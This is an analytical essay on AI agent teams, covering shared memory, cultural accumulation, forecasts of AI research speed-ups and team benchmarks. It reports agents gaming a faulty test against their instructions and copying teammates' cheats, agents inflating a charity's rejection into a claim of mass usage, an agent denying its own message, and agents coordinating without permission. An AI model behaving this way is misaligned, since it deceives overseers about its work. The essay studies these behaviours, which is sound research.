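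After every 40 actions, an agent has to decide what to add to its memory file. When the file gets too long, the agent replaces it with a summary. Summaries tend to keep conclusions but omit the doubts about them. In a later session, the agent may read that it checked a document thoroughly and have no way of knowing which parts it skipped.

The agents try to compensate by writing a lot. They write guides for newcomers but don't tell newcomers about them, and they record lessons that they later have to relearn. They can also search the Village's history, but according to Kozobarich they don't use it in practice. The agents in ScaleMAS, by contrast, gained a lot from a shared store of findings, probably because their question was narrow and their search returned only a few well-ranked results.

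Groups in the Village also treat agreement as evidence. In one game, agents secretly rolled dice to decide who would be a saboteur. Claude Sonnet 4.5 admitted in the group chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. Another agent quoted the message with its timestamp, but Sonnet kept denying it. Some of the others couldn't find the message, and the agent that had first noticed it apologised for spreading unverified information.

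On another occasion, agents spent a day looking for a document they had made up. When people told them it didn't exist, the agents interpreted this as an attempt to deceive them. They treated their records of the search and of their discussions about the document as proof that it was real.

False claims can also grow as agents copy them. For a project on poverty, the agents built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automated rejection. The agents recorded the reply as a sign that the tool was useful. By the end of the project, they were claiming that Heifer's teams used it to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

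Kozobarich chose striking episodes from a project that wasn't a controlled experiment, so the episodes don't show how often such failures happen. Single agents also invent facts and write poor summaries, and the Village includes some older models. Kozobarich expects better models to fix some of these problems, but not the ones that arise from working in a group.

The Fermat runs give some reason for more optimism, because their agents built on each other's work and produced thousands of theorems that depended on earlier ones. But Lean rejects a false proof however many agents believe it, while nothing in the Village tested the claim about Heifer. The graph in Prove2Me also showed agents which results they needed, so using earlier work was part of the task. Without such checks and prompts, equally capable agents may find it much harder to accumulate reliable knowledge.

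### Building on what others wrote

*TerraLingua* (2026) tested what happens when agents can't see what others have written. Twenty agents started on a grid of 2,500 squares, where they had to find food to survive. They could talk to their neighbours, share or steal energy, and have offspring, but none lived longer than 100 time steps. They could also leave short texts, called artefacts, such as maps, plans or rules. In the standard version, later agents could read and change these artefacts. In a second version, agents could still write them, but nobody could see them afterwards.

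When agents could read earlier artefacts, they extended and combined them. One series began with notes on first meetings and led to a protocol for sharing energy, then to a detailed plan that included information from food maps. When the artefacts were invisible, these series stayed short, and groups showed less division of labour and less collective memory than in any other version of the study. Kozobarich concludes that artefacts matter only when agents reuse them.

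This is partly true by definition, since agents can't extend a text they can't see. A better test is whether the texts made the agents more successful, and they seem to have done the opposite. Populations that couldn't read artefacts lasted 2,251 steps on average, compared with 1,671 in the standard version. *TerraLingua* suggests they lasted longer because they had less to process. Populations also died out sooner when agents were given a longer memory, which fits this explanation.

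Telling agents to be creative harmed survival even more. They each wrote nearly twice as many artefacts as agents in the standard version but neglected food and offspring, and their populations lasted only 108 steps on average.

*TerraLingua* shows agents elaborating on each other's texts over many generations, but it doesn't show that they accumulated useful knowledge, as the Inuit did when they improved their tools. It measured the complexity of artefacts by features such as vocabulary and sentence structure, and used another AI model to judge which texts descended from which, but a rule can become longer and more elaborate without helping any agent find food. The experiment ran each version five times, with agents based on a small, older model. Stronger models might write less and make better use of what they read.

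### One accepted cheat

A shared record can also spread bad methods. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents that cheat to pass an automatic check. Each agent received a programming problem with one test that expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent could still cheat by making its program return the wrong answer the test expected.

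When agents running the model gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams and gave each team a record of the code each member had submitted in the previous round. The record labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

The jump from 7% to 94% overstates the influence of teammates because the team instructions also included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Of 68 single agents given this sentence, 30 cheated without having seen another agent cheat. In a later experiment that varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record, going from none to one raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. That is still a large effect, and the rate for an older model, gpt-4.1, rose from 9% to 86%.

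Agents may copy a cheat because they take its acceptance as permission, or because they learn how to do it from the record. Vaid found support for both explanations. Agents copied the same code more often when it was labelled accepted in the record, and adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. But even when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record still cheated.

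Warnings were much less effective once the record had labelled the cheat as accepted. After an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record carried no labels, compared with 82% when it had already labelled the cheat as accepted. Agents in the Village also found it hard to give up a false claim once it was in their records.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One agent in each network always cheated. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but was 12% at the end when they posted warnings. Submissions in these networks carried no "accepted" label, so cheating could spread by example alone.

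The habit of cheating did not always last. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. The gap shrank to 39% compared with 32% when a fresh agent took over with only written notes, so notes that lose useful details can evidently lose bad habits too. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

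AI agents have also coordinated with each other without permission, including in the studies of collusion that Vaid cites.

Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. An earlier study by Hu and colleagues, which Vaid discusses, found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the version or the task. In many of Vaid's experiments, the "teammate" was a planted entry in a file that a single agent read. Developers can therefore test one model at a time for a tendency to copy cheats, as long as they show it what other agents have done.

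## How forecasting models count many copies of an AI

Many forecasts of when AI will transform the world depend on how much AI can speed up AI research. Once AI systems can do that research, a company could put hundreds of thousands of copies to work building their successors. Forecasters assume that a thousand copies would do less than a thousand times the work of one, so they apply a discount for working in parallel. In the best-known models, this discount is a single number, λ, which has to account for duplicated work, lost messages and shared mistakes.

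### A thousand copies that count as sixteen workers

Suppose *N* copies of an AI work at the same time, each at speed *s*. The usual formula for their effective labour is

*E* = *sN*^λ

where λ, the parallelisation exponent, lies between 0 and 1. The unit is one worker at normal speed, so an *E* of 16 means that the team finishes as soon as one worker who thinks 16 times as fast. At λ = 1 nothing goes to waste. At lower values, each copy adds less than the one before.

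| λ | 1,000 copies count as | Increase in copies that matches a tenfold gain in speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 16 workers | 316-fold |
| 0.5 | 32 workers | 100-fold |
| 0.7 | 126 workers | 27-fold |

The exponent λ doesn't apply to speed, so copies that think ten times as fast count for ten times as much whatever the value of λ. A faster worker takes the same steps in the same order and finishes sooner, whereas ten workers have to find ten useful things to do at once.

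### Why history says so little about λ

The exponent comes from the economics of growth, where researchers who duplicate each other's work are said to step on each other's toes. The standard equation goes back to a 1995 paper by Charles Jones:

d*A*/d*t* = δ*R*^λ *A*^(1 − β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *R* is research effort, δ is a constant, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

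Records of past research don't reveal λ on their own, as Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, explains. If research effort grows at a steady rate *g*_R and technology at a steady rate *g*_A, the equation requires that

λ*g*_R = β*g*_A

so the two growth rates give only the ratio of λ to β. Suppose effort and technology both double every year, which makes the ratio 1. Perhaps λ and β are both 1, so that researchers waste nothing but ideas quickly get harder to find. Perhaps both are 0.4, so that researchers duplicate a lot of work but ideas stay fairly easy to find. The record looks the same either way.

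A sudden jump in the number of researchers would make it possible to distinguish the effect of λ from the effect of ideas getting harder, but research fields seldom grow that way. If the number of researchers doubled overnight, progress would immediately speed up by a factor of 2^λ, before ideas had time to get harder. That is a doubling if λ is 1 but only a 32% increase if λ is 0.4.

Even the ratio is uncertain for AI. Tadepalli collects estimates of how fast AI gets more efficient, and they range from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year. These estimates also cover different periods from the figures on research staff.

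Forecasters therefore choose λ largely by judgement. One proposed a median of 0.4 and mentioned possible evidence for values as low as 0.2, which the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt called implausible. At 0.4, a thousand average OpenAI researchers would achieve no more than one average researcher thinking 16 times as fast. At 0.2, one thinking four times as fast would match them.

Greenblatt found a λ of 0.4 fairly reasonable for a smaller step, where it makes 1,000 researchers equal to 100 who think 2.5 times as fast. His own median for changes near the present size of AI companies was about 0.55. He also suspected that the two of them meant different things by λ. It should be lower if it also covers a shortage of computing for experiments than if it covers only the problems of working in parallel.

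The exponent may also fall as teams grow. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Eli Lifland compare three imaginary companies with the same total computing power.

| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median of a leading AI company | Mixed | Like the world's best 100 |

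The automated company represents 200,000 AI copies that think 50 times as fast as people, so they can do 50 years of work in one year. Anyone who expects the slow company to achieve far less than the normal one should, by symmetry, expect the automated company to achieve far more. The post's best guess is that the automated company would progress about 20 times as fast as the normal one.

The comparison treats a fiftyfold increase in staff as worth about as much as the earlier fivefold increase, because it is difficult to use so many researchers. That corresponds to a λ of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 people and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. A constant λ of about 0.42 would give the same total gain, so a value near 0.4 can be reasonable for very large teams even if it is absurd for small ones. If λ keeps falling as teams grow, the formula also comes closer to the logarithmic returns in Henrich's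 model of toolmaking.

### Coders, experiments and research taste

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides the skills used in AI research into coding and research taste, which covers choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them.

The model first combines the coding done by people and AI on many different tasks. The tasks depend on each other, so extra work on one makes up only slightly for a shortage on another. It then raises the total to the power λ, about 0.5 by default, which turns a hundredfold increase in coders into a tenfold increase in speed. Next it combines coding labour *L* with computing for experiments *C*:

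*X* = [*aC*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

*X* is the rate at which the company completes experiments, *a* is the weight on computing, and ρ is about −0.155. If coding labour (*L*) and computing (*C*) both start at 1 and only *L* grows, *X* can never exceed *a*^(1/ρ), because the company runs short of computing. The developers are very unsure how high this limit is, and think unlimited coding labour would speed up research by between 2 and 201 times.

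Finally, the model multiplies *X* by the average research taste in the company. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of a median one. Neither λ nor the ceiling limits the gain from better taste, because someone who chooses better experiments learns more from the same computing power.

These settings allow a rough comparison between numbers and quality. With a ceiling of 20, near the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, and fixed computing for experiments, a thousand times as many coders would speed up research 2.4 times if λ is 0.4 and 4.1 times if it is 0.7. Perfect coordination, with λ at 1, would raise that to only 6.1 times. Raising everyone from median taste to the 99.9th percentile would speed up research 3.7 times with no extra coders. With a ceiling of 201, the thousandfold increase in coders would speed it up 4.1 times if λ is 0.4 and 9.6 times if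 it is 0.7, so coordination matters more if experiments need less computing.

Once AI has taken over all the research, taste largely determines whether progress keeps accelerating. If taste improved but coding and computing did not, each doubling of the research speed-up would take less time than the one before in 38% of the developers' simulations with Lifland's settings. In the median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before. The developers expect further gains in coding to matter less and less, because limited computing for experiments would hold the company back.

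The model barely accounts for how well researchers work together in choosing experiments. It averages the taste of all researchers, so a thousand copies with the same blind spots count as much as a thousand equally good researchers with different ideas. It also applies the same λ to people and AI, although one of its developers has agreed that separate values would be better. The figures for taste are also uncertain, since nobody has worked with a researcher nine standard deviations above the median, whose taste the formula puts at about 50 times that of a typical researcher.

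METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) leaves out the number of copies almost completely. It assumes that people are the bottleneck because they work more slowly than AI. If AI does a share *f* of the tasks, *L* people can concentrate on the rest, and the human labour on each remaining task is

*L* / (1 − *f*)

In this forecasting model, AI doing 90% of the tasks counts as a tenfold increase in labour, whether a thousand copies or a million do those tasks. An exponent then reduces the benefit of more labour, but it applies to the number of people. The share of tasks AI does, *f*, depends on how capable the best AI is, so the forecast is driven by the ability of an individual AI, and coordination between copies has no effect.

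### When faster research leads to better researchers

λ has more influence in models of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI keeps speeding up AI research without any new chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that such feedback could overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. A later paper by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), simulates what would happen next. It starts when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast.

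In this model, computing for experiments and thinking each account for half of progress. Thinking 30 times as fast therefore speeds up research by 30^0.5, or 5.5 times. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds it up less, because λ also applies. Forethought sets λ at 0.6, which gives 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or 2.8 times. Together, the two changes make research about 15 times as fast. Forethought also considers surveys and other methods, and settles on a more cautious median of 8 times.

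After this initial jump, the question is whether each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before. If one doubling takes a time *T*, the next takes

*T* × 2^(β − 0.5λ)

Progress therefore accelerates if 0.5λ is greater than β. Forethought uses *r* for the ratio 0.5λ/β. Its median settings, with β at 0.25, give an *r* of 1.2, so progress accelerates at first. With the same β, progress would slow down if λ were below 0.5, a value well within the range that forecasters dispute.

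Forethought nevertheless labels the loss from parallel work "less important". Its best evidence is about *r* as a whole and comes from how many times AI software doubled in quality for each doubling in the number of researchers. If λ is lower than expected, β must also be lower for *r* to fit that record. The table shows how much this matters.

| λ | Next doubling if β stays at 0.25 | Next doubling if *r* stays at 1.2 |
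|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.5% slower | 2.3% faster |
| 0.5 | No change | 2.8% faster |
| 0.6 | 3.4% faster | 3.4% faster |
| 0.7 | 6.7% faster | 4.0% faster |

Keeping *r* fixed makes sense for human researchers, who produced the historical record, but less sense once AI copies replace them. How hard ideas are to find shouldn't depend much on who is looking, but copies may work in parallel much better or worse than people do. If λ is 0.6 for people and 0.4 for copies, *r* falls from 1.2 to 0.8 when copies take over, and progress slows down. If λ is 0.8 for copies, *r* rises to 1.6. Data on human researchers can't rule out either case.

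Individual ability also affects *r*. Forethought starts from a value of 1.4, based on the history of computer vision. It doubles this value because more efficient training also produces more capable models. It estimates that doubling effective training compute is worth as much as doubling the number of copies twice. Small machine-learning experiments suggested 1.7 doublings of copies, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Further adjustments bring the median down to 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Without the doubling for ability, the same steps would give about 0.6, and progress would slow. However, a separate estimate in the paper that counts only lower running costs is between 1 and 2.

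Davidson expects a large fraction of the progress in such an explosion, and probably most of it, to come from smarter systems, partly because a company would already have so many copies that more would add little. The model has no separate variable for ability, so he converts gains in ability into copies. In his example, researchers who are one standard deviation more productive might be worth three times as many ordinary researchers, which speeds up progress 1.5 times. He then assumes that each further standard deviation brings the same gain.

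Davidson admits that perhaps no number of average people could match a super-genius, and that literal copies can't keep helping at the same rate forever. He hopes the model's two errors roughly cancel out. Most of the "copies" the model adds later are really gains in ability, which could keep helping.

His calculations also leave it uncertain whether smarter models have a large or only a slight advantage over more copies. His settings imply that ten times the effective training compute, with the same number of copies, makes progress four times as fast. When he instead used a survey of AI researchers and an estimate by Greenblatt, progress was 2.2 times as fast. Doubling training compute therefore speeds up progress by 52% in the first calculation and 27% in the second, compared with 23% for doubling the number of copies.

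### Can enough students replace one great researcher?

Tadepalli objects to treating ability and numbers as interchangeable. In the standard model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing. Progress keeps accelerating only if

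λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

where η is how strongly efficiency responds to better AI technology, μ is how quickly the share of tasks that need people shrinks as the technology improves, and σ is how easily work on one task can replace work on another. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold up everything else. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

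Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Efficiency was the harder condition to meet in 80%, which suggests that the amount of AI labour is more likely to run short than the range of tasks AI can do. But the model counts doing a task better as efficiency, so this result isn't evidence that the number of copies matters more than their quality. The model also leaves out the possibility that superhuman taste could drive an explosion. Better teamwork would help to meet both conditions, since λ appears in each.

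In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Tom Cunningham and colleagues measure a model's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines its scores on many benchmarks. Research labour has grown about threefold a year and algorithms have improved at about the same rate, so each percentage increase in labour has produced roughly the same percentage improvement in algorithms. Improving algorithms by a factor of about 2.7 raises the index by roughly 6.5 points. For progress to sustain itself, each one-point gain must therefore increase research labour by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

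A rough calculation from the last two years of AI progress puts the actual increase below that. A better way to organise agents could raise the effect of each point without changing the index.

### Trammell's limit on parallel research

With a constant λ, adding researchers can speed up progress without limit. Even with λ at 0.4, a million times as many researchers would make progress 251 times as fast. Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). Economists usually use "singularity" to mean growth so explosive that, in the equations, technology becomes infinite within a finite time.

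His argument starts from a difference between production and research. A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least double its output by doing everything twice. A second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because two copies of a blueprint are no more useful than one. More researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks, have people or machines do them at the same time, and combine the results.

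Some tasks also have to wait for others. Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them run more tests at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and counts Anthropic's agent teams among them.

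In his model, the scarcer of two things limits research:

effective research = min(*R*, *P*)

*R* is the amount of research effort available, and *P* is the amount that current parallelization technology can put to use. If a company's tools can keep 10,000 agents usefully occupied, running 20,000 brings no benefit until the tools improve. Trammell thinks *P* has usually grown fast enough that the main constraint was a shortage of researchers. Automation could make *P* the main constraint instead, because *R* could suddenly grow much faster.

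Running every possible experiment at once wouldn't get around the limit. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could only be 0 or 1, the model would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. A device that stored them all with today's technology would be so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Realistic AI research also has to wait for long training runs in which each computation depends on the result of an earlier one. A million AI researchers would still need to plan work that doesn't overlap and learn from each other's results.

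The effect of automating research depends on how fast *P* grows. If it keeps up with research effort, the standard models are right. If it grows more slowly than effort but faster than technology in general, there is still a slower explosion. If it grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once but won't make progress accelerate indefinitely.

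This weakens the usual evidence for an explosion. Forecasters compare how fast AI algorithms have improved with how fast research effort has grown. If algorithms have improved more slowly, neither the standard models nor Trammell's model predicts an explosion. If they have improved faster, the standard models predict one, but in Trammell's model the outcome also depends on *P*, which researchers have barely studied.

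Trammell names several things that could offset the limit. Each AI instance could become more intelligent, and its research taste could improve much faster than a person's. AI researchers presumably won't leave to found competing companies, and in some growth models this would help progress a great deal. Developers could eventually make AI teams more varied in their thinking than human ones, though they are now much less varied. He suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

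He also expects a large one-time jump in *P* when AI takes over from people, because new instances can start with everything earlier ones had in context and can share code and records without years of training. The limit would still exist after the jump, though, and a population of AI researchers that keeps growing could reach it again.

It is hard to deny that such a limit exists at any given moment, but how high it is matters much more, and no estimate is available. OpenAI kept about 10,000 agents running in its work on the Navier–Stokes problem, but the work did not show how many were needed. The benefit of extra researchers also probably fades gradually rather than stopping at a sharp limit. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed time. Because the time is fixed, researchers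 could measure the loss from working in parallel with less interference from ideas getting harder to find. They could also test how much that loss shrinks with better coordination tools.

### When AI can improve λ

Trammell's argument treats coordination as something that research can improve. The same idea works in the simpler formula. Raising λ from 0.5 to 0.6 multiplies effective labour by

*N*^0.6 / *N*^0.5 = *N*^0.1

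which is 1.6 for a hundred copies, 2 for a thousand and 4 for a million. Doubling the speed of each copy always multiplies effective labour by 2. Above about a thousand copies, this improvement in coordination is therefore worth more than doubling the speed of every copy. The calculation assumes that the formula holds all the way down to one worker, which is what Greenblatt doubted, so the exact crossover means little. But the benefit of better coordination does grow with the number of copies, while a forecast with a constant λ treats it as zero.

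Agents could then create a second feedback loop by building better tools for working together, which would let the company use more agents, which can improve the tools further. In Forethought's model, raising λ from 0.4 to 0.6 would turn slowing progress into accelerating progress, even if no AI model became more capable.

This loop has its own limit, because λ can't exceed 1. With Forethought's other settings, perfect coordination would raise *r* only to 2. Forethought also lists ways in which AI could learn more efficiently than the human brain. It estimates a gain of 3 to 10 times from better coordination, for instance if copies shared their internal activity directly and not only in words. For all the improvements together, it estimates a gain of between ten thousand and ten billion times, after a reduction for possible double counting. On these guesses, coordination helps but accounts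 for a small part of the possible gain.

### Does λ or ability change the forecasts more?

Ability affects how much AI speeds up research at first more than λ does. Forethought's simple calculation gives a 15-fold speed-up, which falls to 11-fold if λ is 0.4 and rises to 18-fold if it is 0.7. An analysis for *AI 2027*, an earlier forecast by Lifland and others, estimated a 5-fold speed-up for AI that codes better than any person and a 417-fold speed-up for AI that is also a better researcher. A review of the AI Futures model found that the time from fully automated coding to superintelligence is very sensitive to how quickly AI's research taste improves. The review did not list λ among the other influential settings.

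Coordination and individual intelligence are closer to equal in importance for whether progress keeps accelerating. With β fixed in Forethought's model, raising λ from 0.4 to 0.7 raises *r* from 0.8 to 1.4. Leaving out gains in ability lowers *r* from 1.2 to about 0.6. Either change can determine whether progress speeds up or slows down.

These comparisons give some support to forecasters who concentrate on single models. They also show that forecasts do account for coordination, since a λ of 0.5 already removes most of the theoretical output of a thousand copies. But the models aren't independent evidence that ability matters more, because their builders assumed that taste would escape the limits on coding labour and that λ would stay constant as AI improved. Neither assumption is based on measurements of AI teams. Experiments with groups of agents mostly recorded scores on fixed tasks,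 which can't be directly converted into a value of λ for research.

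## Which measurements predict what AI systems achieve together, and their effects

Forecasters mostly follow AI progress through two measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon. Both rate models one at a time. They are a good guide to teams of models if the models that do best alone also do best together, and to AI's effects if people manage to put that ability to use, but neither condition is certain to hold.

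### One scale from 41 benchmarks

A benchmark can measure little further progress once the best models get nearly everything right, so Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one index. When several models have taken the same two benchmarks, their scores show which is harder, and these overlaps let Epoch AI place all the benchmarks and models on one scale. Models score higher on the index by doing better on harder benchmarks.

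For each benchmark, Epoch AI also fits an S-shaped curve that gives the expected score at each level of the index. In its simplest form, such a curve is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's index, *D* is the index at which a model would get half marks, and *k* is how steeply scores rise. With *k* at 0.1, a model ten points above *D* would score 73%.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 on the index, and GPT-5 (2025) scores 150. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The index measures individual models, so a team of a thousand copies of Fable 5.2 has no score of its own.

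### Tasks measured in human working time

The index is an abstract number, whereas METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses hours. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the average time of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

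*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *P* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a person, and *b* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If *h* is eight hours and *b* is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. The horizon measures difficulty by the time a person would take, and agents usually finish much faster.

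A 50% success rate can combine tasks that a model always completes with tasks that it never does. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra copies working independently would help only with the mixed third. If each attempt at those tasks succeeds half the time, six copies and a perfect checker would raise overall success from 50% to 66%. If each attempt at every task had a 50% chance of success, they would raise it to 98%.

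METR's time horizon also leaves out the work that suits teams best. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task, not a thousand-hour one, because many people or agents could easily share them. Its long tasks are typically more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand. A team could finish the thousand problems hundreds of times sooner than one agent without changing the horizon, so the horizon is a poor guide to what teams can do with work that divides easily, such as searching the literature.

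It is less clear whether METR's tests allow teams. METR describes one agent working on each attempt, but it sometimes runs agents using Claude Code, which can start further agents, and it doesn't specify whether those agents may take part. If they may, some of what looks like individual capability comes from coordination.

The trend in METR’s time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the task times as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon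 from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Many of the tasks are also now too easy to measure the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but the true value could have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer results in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the new tasks as much longer and sometimes open-ended. In one task, models designed tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the tests useful.

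### Mazes, shared code and split information

Some benchmarks measure cooperation directly. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) gave pairs of agents a maze in which each could see only part of the map, so they had to combine what they knew and agree on a route. Models that solved mazes well alone often did much worse in pairs, and some small models failed almost completely with certain partners. When one agent was stronger, letting it start often helped. Since the models could solve such mazes when given the whole map, most of the drop probably came from trouble communicating and agreeing.

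*CooperBench* (2026) tested pairs of programming agents. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same program, and their changes could clash if they didn't plan together. The pairs succeeded less often than a single agent that wrote both features. They sent vague or badly timed messages, broke agreements and misjudged what their partner was doing. Better programming skills don't necessarily prevent these failures. But there is little reason to use two agents if one can manage both features. The benchmark therefore measures how much coordination problems reduce success, but gives teams few chances to benefit from working together.

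Both benchmarks tested models from 2025, which are much weaker than those that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, so current models would probably do better. But the Fermat runs can't replace a benchmark score, because nobody knows how much work their agents duplicated or lost.

Another type of test gives each agent information that the others lack. Suppose three agents must choose between two suppliers. All three know the same two facts in favour of supplier B, and each also knows one fact in favour of supplier A that the others don't. If the facts are equally important, each agent alone would choose B, but together they have three facts in favour of A and only two in favour of B. If they voted without talking, they would unanimously pick B, so the group succeeds only if its members share the facts that only they know. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and have used it to show that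 people in groups spend too much time on what everyone already knows.

The number-sorting task that Jha and colleagues used is a simpler version, in which agents must pass on every number but don't have to recognise which facts matter. Hidden profiles test both skills, so they are closer to the bed-net example, where one searcher left out the age of the nets because it seemed unimportant.

### Do solo scores predict team scores?

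In the tests by Kim and colleagues, models that rated higher individually also tended to make better teams. The best guess is therefore usually that whichever of two models does better alone would also make the better team.

Even a strong correlation leaves a good deal unexplained, though. If solo and team scores have a correlation *r*, and team scores have a standard deviation *s*, predictions of team scores from solo scores typically miss by

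*s* √(1 − *r*²)

With *r* at 0.9 and *s* at 15 points, that is about 6.5 points. The link would also look weaker among only the best models, as with students recruited from one university. If those models differ only a third as much in solo ability, the correlation drops to about 0.57.

Solo scores are much worse at predicting how much a team will gain from better organisation. Qi, Zhao and colleagues raised a team's score by almost 20 points by better ranking the contents of its shared store, while keeping the same model. Jha and colleagues got better teams by training small models to cooperate.

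Researchers could extend Epoch AI's curves to teamwork by giving many models the same team benchmark, with the same tools and number of agents, and plotting the scores against each model's index. If the points lie close to one curve, the index is enough to predict team performance. If newer models lie further and further above it, teamwork is improving faster than solo ability, and forecasts based on solo scores will be too low. This requires results from several generations of models, and the 2025 benchmarks cover only the first.

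### More code, but few more releases

Agents' benchmark results can also differ from what reaches users. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Before a release, people still do much of the work of deciding what to build, checking the code and taking responsibility for it.

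Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, uses a standard economic formula to go from code to results:

*U* = *M*^β

*M* is how many times as much code a researcher produces, β is the share of working time spent on coding before AI, and *U* is how many times as much the researcher achieves overall. Anthropic reported that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. With β at one half, that would make each researcher about 2.8 times as productive, even if AI helped only with code. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, partly because AI probably speeds up unimportant code the most.

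The same formula applies to software releases. If coding activity rose by the full 180%, *M* is 2.8, and a 30% rise in releases implies that coding is only about a quarter of the work. Alternatively, coding could be half the work, with useful code growing by just 69%. Kwa mentions an earlier METR trial in which developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI, so some of the extra code may be padding. Either way, measuring AI's effect by the amount of code greatly overstates it.

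Kwa accounts for limited computing power in AI research by applying a weighting that Greenblatt proposed, and finds that if researchers were 2.8 times as productive, research as a whole would be only 1.77 times as fast.

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models the human part of the work. A task consists of *E* decisions. A share ν of them are new to the agents, so a person has to specify what is wanted. People also spend effort *c* per decision on dividing up the task and on checking and correcting the output. Human effort is then

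*H* = (ν + *c*)*E*

In Liang's simulations with ν at 0.3, better agents cut human effort from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision, but doubling the size of the task still doubled the effort. A manager with better agents could supervise more than twice as much work before running out of time.

The proportionality comes from Liang's assumptions, not from data, and it can fail. In Anthropic's first successful Fermat run, people had little to do because the one-line theorem determined what counted as success and a computer checked every step. Most software has no such definition of success. Customers often find out what they want by using an early version, and someone has to watch them use it.

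Coordination between people and AI is a different quantity from coordination among AIs. Agents could divide work perfectly and still wait days for a manager to approve it. Better AI teams might make the wait longer by producing more for the manager to read. They could also shorten it, for example if a lead agent checked the work of twenty others and presented the manager with a single decision.

### Underestimated progress and slow institutions

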